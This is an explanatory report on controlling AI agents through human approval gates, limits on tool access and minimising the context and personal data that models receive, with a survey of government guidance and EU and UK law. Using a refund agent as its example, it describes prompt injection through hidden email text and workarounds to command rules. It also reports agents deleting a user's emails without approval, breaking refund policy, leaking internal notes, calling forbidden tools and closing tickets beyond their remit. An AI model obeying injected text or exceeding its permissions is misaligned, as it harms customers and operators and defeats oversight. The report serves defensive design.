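# Controlling AI agents: human approval, limits on tool access, and minimising the tokens and personal data given to models

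## What can an AI agent do, and which controls limit it?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. A tool is any function that software can run at the model's request, such as searching a mailbox, looking up an order or refunding a card payment. When a language model has no tools, a person decides what to do with the text it produces, but an agent's output goes straight into other systems, so its errors can delete files, send wrong payments or leak records.

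Businesses already use agents to write code, answer customers and handle internal requests. They have three main ways to limit the damage an agent can do. They can require a person to approve certain actions. They can restrict the tools, accounts and data that the agent can reach. They can also reduce the text and personal data that the model receives. These controls act at different points in the agent's loop.

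### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and puts out text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does everything else, such as running tool calls, keeping the history and enforcing rules. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its coding product Claude Code in its glossary as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the two parts work together in OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives nearly the same account for Claude:

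1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at that step: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, the user's request and the history so far.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments.
3. The harness executes the call, or refuses to.
4. The harness adds the result to the context and sends the whole of it to the model again.
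5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call in it.

In Anthropic's example, the task is to fix some failing tests. The model requests a test run, and the harness returns three failures. The model then requests the two relevant files, followed by an edit and another test run, and finally writes that the tests pass. The harness carries out each request, so the model never touches a file itself.

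Software can enforce limits between the model's request and the resulting action, a gap that *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a paper on agents that work with shared data, calls the execution boundary. Software can also enforce limits earlier, by leaving a tool or a customer's address out of the context before the model produces anything. The paper therefore slightly overstates the case when it describes the boundary as the only place where enforcement is possible.

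The context also keeps growing. Models read text in tokens, units that are often part of a word, and every model has a maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in answer to a single message and exhaust that maximum. Harnesses deal with this by replacing the older history with a summary, which is called compaction. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost in the process.

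### A refund agent

An imaginary online retailer has a support agent with four tools. `read_mail` opens a customer's message, `get_order` looks up an order, `issue_refund` pays money back and `send_reply` emails the customer.

A customer writes that her $40 kettle arrived cracked. The model calls `read_mail`, and the harness returns her message, which includes an order number. The model calls `get_order` with that number and gets back a record showing one $40 kettle, delivered six days ago and paid for by card, and an email address that matches the sender's. The retailer's policy, included in the system prompt, allows refunds on damaged goods within 30 days. The model calls `issue_refund` for $40 to the original card, and the payment system returns a confirmation. The model calls `send_reply` to tell the customer. Then it writes a short closing message with no tool call, and the loop ends.

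*trajectory-judge* (2026), which studies automated grading of agents' work, sets eight rules for an agent that handles refunds. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for that item and confirm eligibility before issuing a refund. It must refund exactly the authorised amount, and escalate the case if the customer does not qualify. Its tool calls may contain only values that come from the goal or from something it has already read, and its reply may include only claims supported by what it has read. An agent that pays the correct refund but does the checks afterwards still breaks these rules.

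### Action-space and autonomy

How dangerous such an agent is depends on its action-space and its autonomy, which people often confuse. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates the two. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to act towards its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved.

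An agent can have a lot of autonomy but a small action-space, or little autonomy but a large action-space. IMDA illustrates the first with a software agent that can search and read any file to diagnose a fault but cannot change anything, and the second with an agent that can browse the web and modify files but needs a person's approval at each step.

The refund agent has a small action-space. Two of its tools only read data, and the other two change something outside the agent. A $50 cap on `issue_refund` would make the space smaller still. The retailer could choose the agent's autonomy separately, without changing its tools. IMDA lists four degrees of human involvement: a person approves every action, only significant ones such as payments, only critical ones such as payments above a set amount, or none, with at most an audit afterwards. The action-space of a computer-use agent is much harder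 to define, because its main tool is a whole computer and browser, and it can do nearly anything that a person at the keyboard could.

The two concepts don't cover how much data an agent receives. Two refund agents can have the same tools and the same freedom, while `get_order` returns five fields to one and a customer's entire history to the other. IMDA counts access to sensitive data as a separate risk factor, and minimisation limits that access.

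### Three ways the refund goes wrong

A model can issue a mistaken refund without an attacker's involvement if it calls `issue_refund` with the wrong order, amount or card. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a set of test tasks for workplace agents, includes a task in which two customer accounts look alike and the agent must act on the right one.

A trace in *LedgerAgent* (2026) shows a subtler error. In a retail test task, a customer who had paid by gift card wanted to return a $989.70 tablet and have the money refunded to a Mastercard. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's profile. The agent had read the order, including the payment method, but still offered to refund the Mastercard, and the customer agreed. A policy check in the software then intercepted the refund and returned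 the reason to the model. The customer's approval was not a safeguard here because the rule exists to protect the shop.

Small error rates also add up over a long task. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer interviewed in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), gave the example of a system that is 95% accurate on each step but "chaotic" over twenty. If the errors are independent and none are corrected, the chance of completing all twenty steps without an error is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For the four tool calls of the kettle refund, it is about 81%. The 95% is an illustration, not a measurement, and real agents recover from some errors because the loop feeds error messages back to them. Still, the arithmetic shows why an agent that does well in a short demonstration can disappoint on a long job.

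Suppose the email about the kettle ends with an instruction to the assistant, in white text on a white background, to refund $400 to a different card. `read_mail` returns the whole message, and the harness adds it to the context. If the model acts on that line, the retailer has suffered a prompt injection, which is text in the data an agent reads that the model wrongly treats as an instruction.

The problem arises because instructions and data reach the model as one body of text. Harnesses label the parts, but the labels only influence the model and don't guarantee that it will follow them. In OpenAI's system, Bolin explains, each item has a role that indicates how much weight it should have, with the system's messages above the user's. *Subjects, Not Authors* cites a test in which GPT-4 agents followed injected instructions about 24% of the time, and nearly twice as often when the attacker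 reinforced the wording. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the figure is weak evidence of current rates, and defences have become a field of their own.

An attacker can mislead an agent without writing an instruction. In another task of *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, the user asks for a brief summary of a support ticket's status. In a comment on the ticket, the customer claims that a staff member has already promised him a full refund and a discount. An agent that repeats this claim as fact could help him get money that staff may never have promised.

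**A reply can disclose another customer's data.** If the model searches for an order by surname and `get_order` returns two customers, the reply might quote the wrong one's home address. The nearest documented case involves a shop's internal notes rather than a second customer's data. In a test from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a refund agent reads a customer profile containing disqualifying flags. Its working text restates a rule already in its context, that it should tell the customer about a specialised review without revealing the internal flags. Its reply still lists them, including a note of "concerns about past refund behavior".

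Taking away `issue_refund` would not stop the refund agent from promising a refund through `send_reply`, and a reply can cost money too. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after his flight. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* that the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap suspended its AI agent in July 2026 because the agent had confirmed a price rise that was really a typo in an email.

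### Where each control acts

Each control has its own place in the loop, and none of them covers all three failures well.

| Control | Where it acts | Mistaken refund | Hidden instruction | Disclosed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | After the model proposes a call, before the harness executes it | A person compares $400 with a $40 order and refuses | A person refuses the strange payment, if she notices it | A person reads the reply before it leaves |
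| Access limits | Where software determines which tools exist and which calls succeed | `issue_refund` rejects any sum above the order total and any card but the original | The same checks hold, whatever the email says | `get_order` returns only the sender's own orders |
| Minimisation | Where the harness builds the context | Little help, and some harm if the cut text held a fact the model needed | Little help, since the agent has to read the email | An address that never enters the context cannot turn up in the reply |

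An approval gate is a point where the harness pauses and executes an action only if a person approves it. That person is "in the loop". Someone who watches the agent act by itself and can step in is "on the loop". If the agent is making a payment, they may step in only after the money has been sent.

Access limits usually follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task needs. The Claude Code harness combines such limits with human approval. Its operator writes rules that deny a tool call, send it to a person for approval or allow it. The software checks the rules in that order, so a broad denial overrides a narrower permission. According to Anthropic, a rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the context, so the model never sees it. A rule that denies only certain uses leaves the tool visible and blocks those calls when the model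 makes them. The model then receives a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed. The new approach may be harmless, but it may also be another way to reach the same forbidden result, so the limits have to cover those other routes too.

For agents that run code, a rule against one command can miss another that does the same thing. In Anthropic's example, a rule against `git push`, which publishes code, does not catch `git -C . push`. A sandbox, an isolated environment whose file and network limits are enforced outside the model, prevents such workarounds. According to the University of Vermont's advice on Claude Code, the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox, so its limits hold whatever a command tries to do. The refund agent runs no code, so its limits belong in the four tools and the systems behind them.

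### Why an instruction is not a limit

Instead of using these controls, the retailer could write "never refund more than the order total, and ask before paying" in the system prompt. That would often work, but like any other text in the context, the instruction works only by influencing what the model produces next.

In February 2026, an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source platform, began deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, without her approval. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so, and this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. In a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary lost her instruction. She had to run to the computer to stop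 the agent. Goldman reports that it deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails. Yue was not certain that she had found every cause. Whatever the cause, her approval requirement was only a written instruction. If the agent had not had permission to delete emails from the account, it could not have deleted them even after losing that instruction.

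In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a simulated customer pressed a retail agent to send a refund to a PayPal account that had not been used to pay for the order. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time, and broke the shop's policy even though its system prompt stated it. When software checked the payment method before the agent could use the refund tool, the agent refused the request and passed the case to a person.

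*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how often three models called tools that their instructions prohibited. In adversarial scenarios, they did so 48–68% of the time. Listing exactly which tools were permitted in the prompt lowered the rate to between 4% and 37%, depending on the model. Filtering the forbidden tools out of the context lowered it to zero. This is a preprint by one independent researcher, and the zero follows from the design, since a model can hardly pick a tool it is never offered. The effect of the better prompt is more informative, because it reduced forbidden calls a great deal but never to zero, and nobody could have predicted the size of the reduction from the model's general ability.

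Prompts are still needed because a software limit enforces only the rules its author wrote. A cap on refunds, for example, cannot establish whether a kettle was really cracked. The agent has to judge that, guided by its prompt, but other controls should limit what it can pay out if it judges wrongly.

### Three meanings of "token"

The word "token" in the third control has three meanings. For language models, a token is a unit of text, and providers bill by the number of tokens. In computer security, a token is often a secret that lets software into an account, such as the "per-agent identity tokens" that IMDA recommends. In data protection, a token can be a stand-in that replaces a piece of personal data. IMDA describes a payroll agent that works only with opaque reference identifiers for employees, while their salaries and bank details stay in a secure environment that the agent cannot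 read.

Here, "token" always means the unit of text. A login secret is a credential, and a stand-in such as CUSTOMER_1 is a placeholder.

"Token minimisation" is not an established regulatory term. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, for example, refers to data instead, asking government agencies to minimise "unnecessary data retention and sensitive information exposure". The phrase combines an engineering practice, giving the model no more text than the task needs, with data minimisation, the legal principle that personal data must be limited to what the purpose requires. A harness does both when it drops a customer's old orders from the context, because the text gets shorter and the model receives less information about her. But it can also do one without the other. Summarising a long complaint in two lines saves money, but if the summary includes the home address, the model still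 receives it. Replacing "Ana Ruiz" with CUSTOMER_1 hides her name from the model but may well use more tokens than the name did.

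## What do governments tell organisations to do?

Singapore, Australia and Canada have each published guidance on agents, and cyber security agencies from five countries have jointly written a fourth document. None of the four is a law. They all recommend human approval for serious actions, narrow access to tools and limits on data, but they differ on which tasks an agent should do at all and how closely people need to watch it. Some laws also require human involvement, mostly where a machine makes decisions about people, so they don't cover many of the accidents that agents cause.

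### Who wrote the guidance, and for whom

IMDA wrote Singapore's framework for any organisation that wants to deploy agents, whether it builds or buys them. The first version appeared in January 2026. IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June. The new version explains when to prefer software limits over prompts, and advises organisations to track how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take to respond. The framework is voluntary, and each organisation decides whether it can accept the risk that remains after its controls.

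The joint document is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It too is only advice, and is meant for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry, including the companies that develop agents.

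The third document applies only to Australian government agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced it in June as an addendum to the government's existing technical standard for AI. Unlike the other three, it separates what agencies "must" do from what they "should" do. They "must" have human oversight, give each agent its own identity, and authorise it to reach only the information and tools it requires. They "should" list the tools each agent needs, limit it to those, and have approvals for high-impact tools.

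The two overlap, because an agency that authorises an agent to use only the tools it requires has already limited its tools. The difference matters more for approvals, because an agency could arguably meet the "must" by having an employee watch an agent, without ever asking her to approve the agent's use of a dangerous tool.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* is non-binding guidance for federal departments and agencies. However, the government tells departments to check whether their agent falls under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which is mandatory for them. The guide's two principles specific to agents are bounded autonomy, which means tight limits on data, tools and permissions, and recoverability, which means staff can pause an agent and return the system to a safe state.

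One of the guide's illustrative cases shows why an agency needs both. A service agent is supposed only to draft replies, but during a surge in requests it starts closing tickets, because some actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a ticket as resolved. In the well-run version, the agent isn't given the ability to change a ticket's status. Tickets are still closed, but an alert catches this and employees reopen the cases. The Canadian government counts this as a success for the safeguards, but the access limit failed, probably because nobody had checked what a permitted action would trigger in another system.

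| Guidance | Human approval | Tool access | Data or token limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA, Singapore | Organisations "should" define checkpoints that require approval, especially before sensitive actions | They "should consider" allowing only the minimum tools for the task, preferably through software limits | They "should consider" allowing only the minimum data for the task |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Recommended before high-impact actions; designers or operators decide when, never the agent | Recommended: minimum privileges and an approved list of tools and versions | Recommended: no broad access to sensitive data, and caps on the resources an agent uses |
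| Digital Transformation Agency, Australia | Oversight in or on the loop is a "must"; approvals for high-impact tools are a "should" | Authorisation for required tools only is a "must"; choosing, listing and limiting tools is a "should" | Authorisation for required information only is a "must"; minimising memory is a "should" |
| Government of Canada | A confirmation step before any action that changes a system, unless the impact is "demonstrably low" and the action "trivially reversible" | Agents "should" have tight limits on tools; read-only by default where possible | Agents "should" have tight limits on data; caps on what they can access and how often they can act |

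The Australian addendum comes closest to advising token minimisation. In its advice on memory, the Digital Transformation Agency notes that keeping a whole conversation takes more storage and tokens, while keeping only the latest messages uses less of both but may lose context and reduce quality. It leaves agencies to choose between them.

The $40 kettle refund would be handled differently under each document. Under Canada's rule, a person would confirm every refund, because the agent is spending money and card payments are not trivial to reverse. Under IMDA's framework, the retailer could set an amount below which the agent pays without asking. The retailer would meet Australia's "must" requirement if an employee watched the refunds and could stop them. The cyber agencies recommend human approval where an error would be costly, so they might allow a $40 refund without it, but they might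 also object to using the agent at all, because it moves money and reads customers' personal data.

### The disagreement over risk and oversight

The cyber agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", mainly because nobody can yet check an agent well enough to trust it with more. Agents inherit the weaknesses of language models, including prompt injection, and every added tool or data source gives attackers another way in. Testing methods are also immature. Small changes in wording can alter the results, and the tests capture only part of what happens in real use. The agencies say this makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". Agents may also behave differently during a test. Until agents can be checked more reliably, the agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also suggest that some repetitive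 work is better simplified or dropped than handed to an agent.

The same agencies recommend human approval for high-stakes actions such as system resets and the deletion of critical records, so their advice to use agents only for low-risk work is less strict than it looks. Approval is useful partly because an agent with a harmless task can still take a harmful action. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

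The Digital Transformation Agency puts more weight on the benefits governments hope to get from agents. It expects agents to help most with high-volume, rules-based work, which they can do faster and at greater scale than staff. Much of that benefit would be lost if a person had to approve every step. The agency therefore accepts human-on-the-loop operation, as long as the agent leaves auditable records and staff can intervene when needed.

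An agency could in principle follow both pieces of Australian advice by letting staff watch agents that do only low-risk work. But in the Digital Transformation Agency's announcement, its deputy chief executive, Lucy Poole, suggests that agents could gather data for compliance reviews and collect the information that staff need to approve applications for services. Both tasks would usually involve personal or confidential data, which the Australian Signals Directorate wants to keep away from agents.

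IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "impractical at scale", because agents act too fast for people to catch a bad action before it does harm. People who must review constantly also develop alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes. IMDA instead recommends that people approve actions at selected points, while software monitors the rest and alerts someone when an agent does something unusual.

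This is also an argument against relying on Australia's human-on-the-loop model. A clerk watching an agent make hundreds of tool calls has little chance of stopping a harmful one, and the cyber agencies warn that agents can outpace human monitoring. This approach can work if the agent is slow, if its actions are easy to undo, or if software picks out the few calls that need attention. Canada at least requires departments to plan how much oversight an agent will need, who will provide it and what happens when reviewers get tired.

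IMDA is much more willing than the cyber agencies to let agents do sensitive work. Its case studies include agents that run a payroll, screen job candidates and draft memos on the sources of private banking customers' wealth, all within strict limits. The bank's agents, for example, only extract and check information and write drafts, while people make the decisions. But IMDA advises against using an unmodified version of OpenClaw, the platform behind Summer Yue's email agent, in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions, because it came with few security controls.

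The cyber agencies judge an agent mainly by its task, while IMDA also considers the controls around it. IMDA's approach is more useful to a bank or a payroll company, which has few non-sensitive tasks to automate. But it depends on the organisation being able to tell whether its controls work, and the cyber agencies doubt that anyone can do this reliably yet. The cyber agencies' rule is safer for an organisation without the expertise to test its own agents.

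### NIST's unfinished work in the United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on more technical guidance. It began the year by asking companies and researchers how to secure agents, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that these threats are holding back adoption. Respondents thought established security practices still applied but needed adapting, and wanted the government to provide implementation guidance and promote standards.

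NIST's most developed project deals with identity, meaning how a system can identify which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a draft plan in February. The plan drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which in November still described the demonstration project as planned.

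In the meantime, NIST staff have published their thinking in blog posts. Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, argues that agents need strong identity controls and also discusses human approval. According to *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊*, from the Japanese technology site @IT, NIST warns that people who get frequent approval requests may start accepting them by reflex, as they do with login prompts on a phone. Relying too much on approvals can even weaken accountability, because a record of consent means little if the person never read the request. NIST points to an alternative in which people approve a "flight plan" in advance and software keeps the agent within it.

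That puts NIST's position closer to Singapore's than to a rule that people must confirm every change. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October with ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity and minimal, temporary and revocable access, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. NIST also says that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. A detailed practice guide is supposed to follow.

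Guidance on security controls for agents is further behind. NIST plans to adapt SP 800-53, its large catalogue of controls, for single agents and for groups of agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists both versions as proposed, but the only outline released so far covers predictive AI. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 made federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with that term. NIST's newer pages therefore refer to AI agents as "SI agents".

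NIST, NSA and CISA have also published practices for handling incidents involving agents, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate them. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that this focus leaves the victims of such incidents exposed. Much of the other guidance is also written for whoever runs the agent and offers little to an outside company whose systems the agent damages.

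### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its rules on human oversight cover only high-risk systems. These include systems that select job applicants, systems that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Under Article 14, a company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

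Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. A human-on-the-loop system could comply if the person watching it had the information, time and means to intervene. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. The rules for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and postponed the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

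An agent that ranks job applicants in the EU will normally fall under Article 14. The refund agent, a coding agent and an assistant that sorts someone's email will not, however much damage they can do. Coverage depends on what the agent is used for, so a company that sets a general office agent to rank applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and take on the provider's duties, even if it builds nothing new.

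### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to every industry. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

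Article 22 clearly covers an agent that rejects loan applications by itself, but not one that deletes a company's database, because that agent has made no decision about a person. The refund agent is a less clear case. Refusing a $40 refund for a cracked kettle is probably too minor to count as a significant effect, but a customer with a legal right to the money could argue that the refusal has a legal effect.

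In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it much harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the agent recommends. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman a credit score, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, since the lender chose what to do with the score. The court held that calculating the score was already an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, people would lose their protection, because the lender would not know how the agency had reached the score and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

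The same reasoning could apply to an agent that recommends rejecting a job applicant, if the recruiter almost always follows its advice. The recommendation may then count as the decision, and the recruiter's approval would not exempt it from Article 22. SCHUFA concerned a score that one company passed to another, so how far the ruling applies is less certain when the agent and the recruiter belong to the same company. But the ruling still gives companies a reason to record how often their reviewers disagree with an agent, which IMDA recommends for other reasons.

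### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated assessment of someone's personal characteristics or behaviour. The Act sets no minimum time for a review and no level of expertise for the reviewer, but ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

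The UK is also more permissive than the EU about letting agents make significant decisions about people without human involvement. An organisation may generally do this if it informs the person about the decision and lets them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

Like Article 22, the test applies only to significant decisions about individuals that use their personal data. A bank might use an agent to screen loan applications and have an employee approve its recommendations. Her involvement is probably meaningful if she can see the applicant's file, understands why the agent recommends a refusal and has the authority to overrule it. If she approves two hundred refusals an hour from a list of names, it probably is not, and the bank has to treat those refusals as automated decisions.

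## When should an agent stop and ask a person?

The law requires human involvement in some decisions about people. For everything else an agent does, the organisation running it has to decide when the agent should stop and ask. Errors get through if the agent asks too rarely, but asking too often takes up staff time, delays customers and makes the people who answer less attentive.

### From approving every step to watching

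Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 widely used agent products and found that 15 pause to let a user approve or reject actions. They take this as evidence that human approval is more reliable than automated checks. This evidence is weak, because approval prompts are also easy to build and shift some responsibility onto the user.

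Organisations can involve people in five main ways. In the strictest, a person sees every tool call before it runs and approves or refuses it. At the online retailer, an employee would make four decisions for the $40 kettle refund, two of them only about reading data. Wang and colleagues note that a coding agent can trigger dozens of prompts for one request to reorganise the code for logins. Even when a person checks every step, they can miss errors that no single step reveals. For example, if a customer had two orders and the agent looked up the wrong one, every later call would match the record on the employee's screen.

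A person can instead approve a plan before the agent starts. Devin, a coding agent, asks for this approval and for a second review when the code is finished. IMDA suggests letting the person edit the plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it. But the person approves the plan before the agent has read most of the data. An employee could approve "check the order, refund the customer if she qualifies, then reply" without knowing that hidden text in the email will lead the agent to request $400. Approving a plan therefore protects the retailer only if software holds the agent to specific limits, such as a maximum payment.

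A third option is to require approval only for selected actions. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, reads files freely but by default needs approval to edit them, run operating-system commands or make network requests. The person reviews only those actions, so they won't catch errors in the others. For example, if the retailer requires approval only for `issue_refund`, nobody checks the replies.

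With escalation, the agent works alone until it or the software around it hands a case to a person, who sees the whole case and can usually take it over. In *SemaClaw*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) build both routes into a harness for personal agents. The software stops high-risk tool calls until the user authorises them, and the agent can also ask for clarification. If escalation depends on the agent's own doubts, it misses mistakes the agent is confident about. The retail agent that offered to refund a gift-card purchase to a Mastercard handed the case to no one, and only a software check stopped the payment.

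The loosest arrangement is to let a person watch the agent through a log or live display and pause or end the run if necessary, but fast actions finish before she can react. In *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, the agent's code checks for a stop order only between actions, because killing a program midway can leave data half changed. A payment already under way would still go through, even if she reacted promptly.

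### Singapore's four triggers

An organisation that gates only some actions has to choose which ones. IMDA suggests four triggers for human approval:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making final decisions in healthcare or law, or doing anything that may create liability
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- atypical behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
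- limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount

Read literally, the second trigger would require the refund agent to stop and ask a person before every refund and every reply. But IMDA offers the list only as examples, so the retailer could still set a payment threshold.

The trigger for atypical behaviour can catch problems that nobody thought to list. A customer's fifth refund in a month may be small and within policy, but a person should still check it. The software can only notice it by having a record of what is normal, which a new agent doesn't have yet.

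IMDA's case studies show how companies apply these ideas. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, treats hiring as high-stakes and keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection. Tencent lets users set their own limits, so a team might allow routine edits in a prototype but require approval in a project that can reach live systems.

The most detailed example of tiered approval comes from Dayos, a company that automates business software and replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. It scored every type of ticket on three questions: how bad an error would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put each type in one of three tiers:

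| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | The agent proposes a solution and the employee who raised the ticket confirms it; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Corrections to links between systems, failed connections | The agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix; a qualified engineer must approve it |
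| 3 | 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions, releases of new software | People do the work and the agent takes no part |

Dayos says the switch saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rates, so it shows that tiers are practical but not that they are safe. The first-tier actions, which Dayos calls fully reversible, also look riskier than that label suggests. An engineer can cancel a password reset, but an impostor who requested it may already have read the employee's email, which nobody can undo. The confirmation step wouldn't stop him, because he would be the one confirming. A company that copies this system should ask whether it can reverse an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

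### What happens at an approval gate

An approval gate works in five steps:

1. The harness checks the model's tool call against its rules and finds that the call needs approval.
2. The harness pauses the run and saves its state, including the history and the proposed call with all its arguments. Saving matters because the reviewer may be away. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that notify someone by email or Slack and continue when she approves.
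3. The harness shows the reviewer exactly what the agent wants to do.
4. The harness records her decision. *enclawed* writes each request and answer to a log in which every entry is cryptographically linked to the one before, so anyone checking it can detect later tampering.
5. The harness resumes the run with her answer. *Sema Code* (2026), an engine for coding agents, gives her four options: approve this one operation, allow such operations permanently, reject it and end the run, or send a correction for the model to reconsider.

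The usefulness of the review depends largely on what the harness shows the reviewer in the third step. IMDA recommends short, clear requests that state the risk, not long logs. CodeBuddy, for instance, explains in plain language that a cryptic database command will make a backup and leave the original unchanged. For a refund, the reviewer should see the amount, the destination card and the order total side by side. The harness should take these details from the tool call and the shop's records, not from the model's description, because a model misled by hidden text may describe a fraudulent payment as routine.

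The pause can also fail. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) sets out what users reasonably expect of one: no action that needs approval runs before the decision, a rejected action never runs, no action runs twice when work resumes, and nothing more happens after a stop. Khan tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents, and none met all the expectations that applied to it. In all five that offered approval before an action, one action waited for approval while another from the same step went ahead. If the refund agent requested a refund and a reply together, the reply could tell the customer that her money was coming while an employee was still deciding. One framework design also repeated work on resuming, so a message sent before the pause could go out twice.

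When Khan ran real models on these frameworks, actions went ahead despite a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This happened every time a model requested the actions together. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time and the flaw did not appear. It is therefore mostly dormant in everyday use, although Khan could trigger it reliably with a prompt injection. The work is a preprint by a single researcher, but his tests of the pause itself involve no model, so others can repeat them exactly.

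*Metis* (2026), a control layer for software agents, avoids the early reply by settling every pending question in a batch before it starts any approved action. But if the employee refuses the refund, a reply promising it could still go out, so the harness should discard that reply and let the model write a new one.

### Silence and the scope of an approval

If nobody answers a request, the harness should treat it as refused, because nobody has decided to allow it. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when supervisors are unreachable, and when an agent tries something new that no approval policy covers. Staff are most likely to miss requests when they are asleep or overloaded. If silence counted as approval, an attacker could get a payment through by flooding them with requests.

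*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a pause with an optional time limit, after which the run resumes. A developer who uses this pause as an approval gate could accidentally let an unapproved action go ahead when the time runs out, so the resumed run must check whether anyone approved it.

Refusing a request can also do harm. If an agent asks permission to block a suspicious card payment and nobody replies, refusing by default lets the payment through. For urgent actions like this, the organisation should choose a safe default in advance, such as holding the payment for an hour, and name a second person to ask.

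An approval should cover only the action the reviewer saw. If she approves a $40 refund to the original card, the harness should attach her approval to that order, amount and card, and let the agent use it once. If the model then changes the amount to $400, it needs a new approval. The harness should check the order again before paying, because a colleague may have refunded the customer while the request was waiting.

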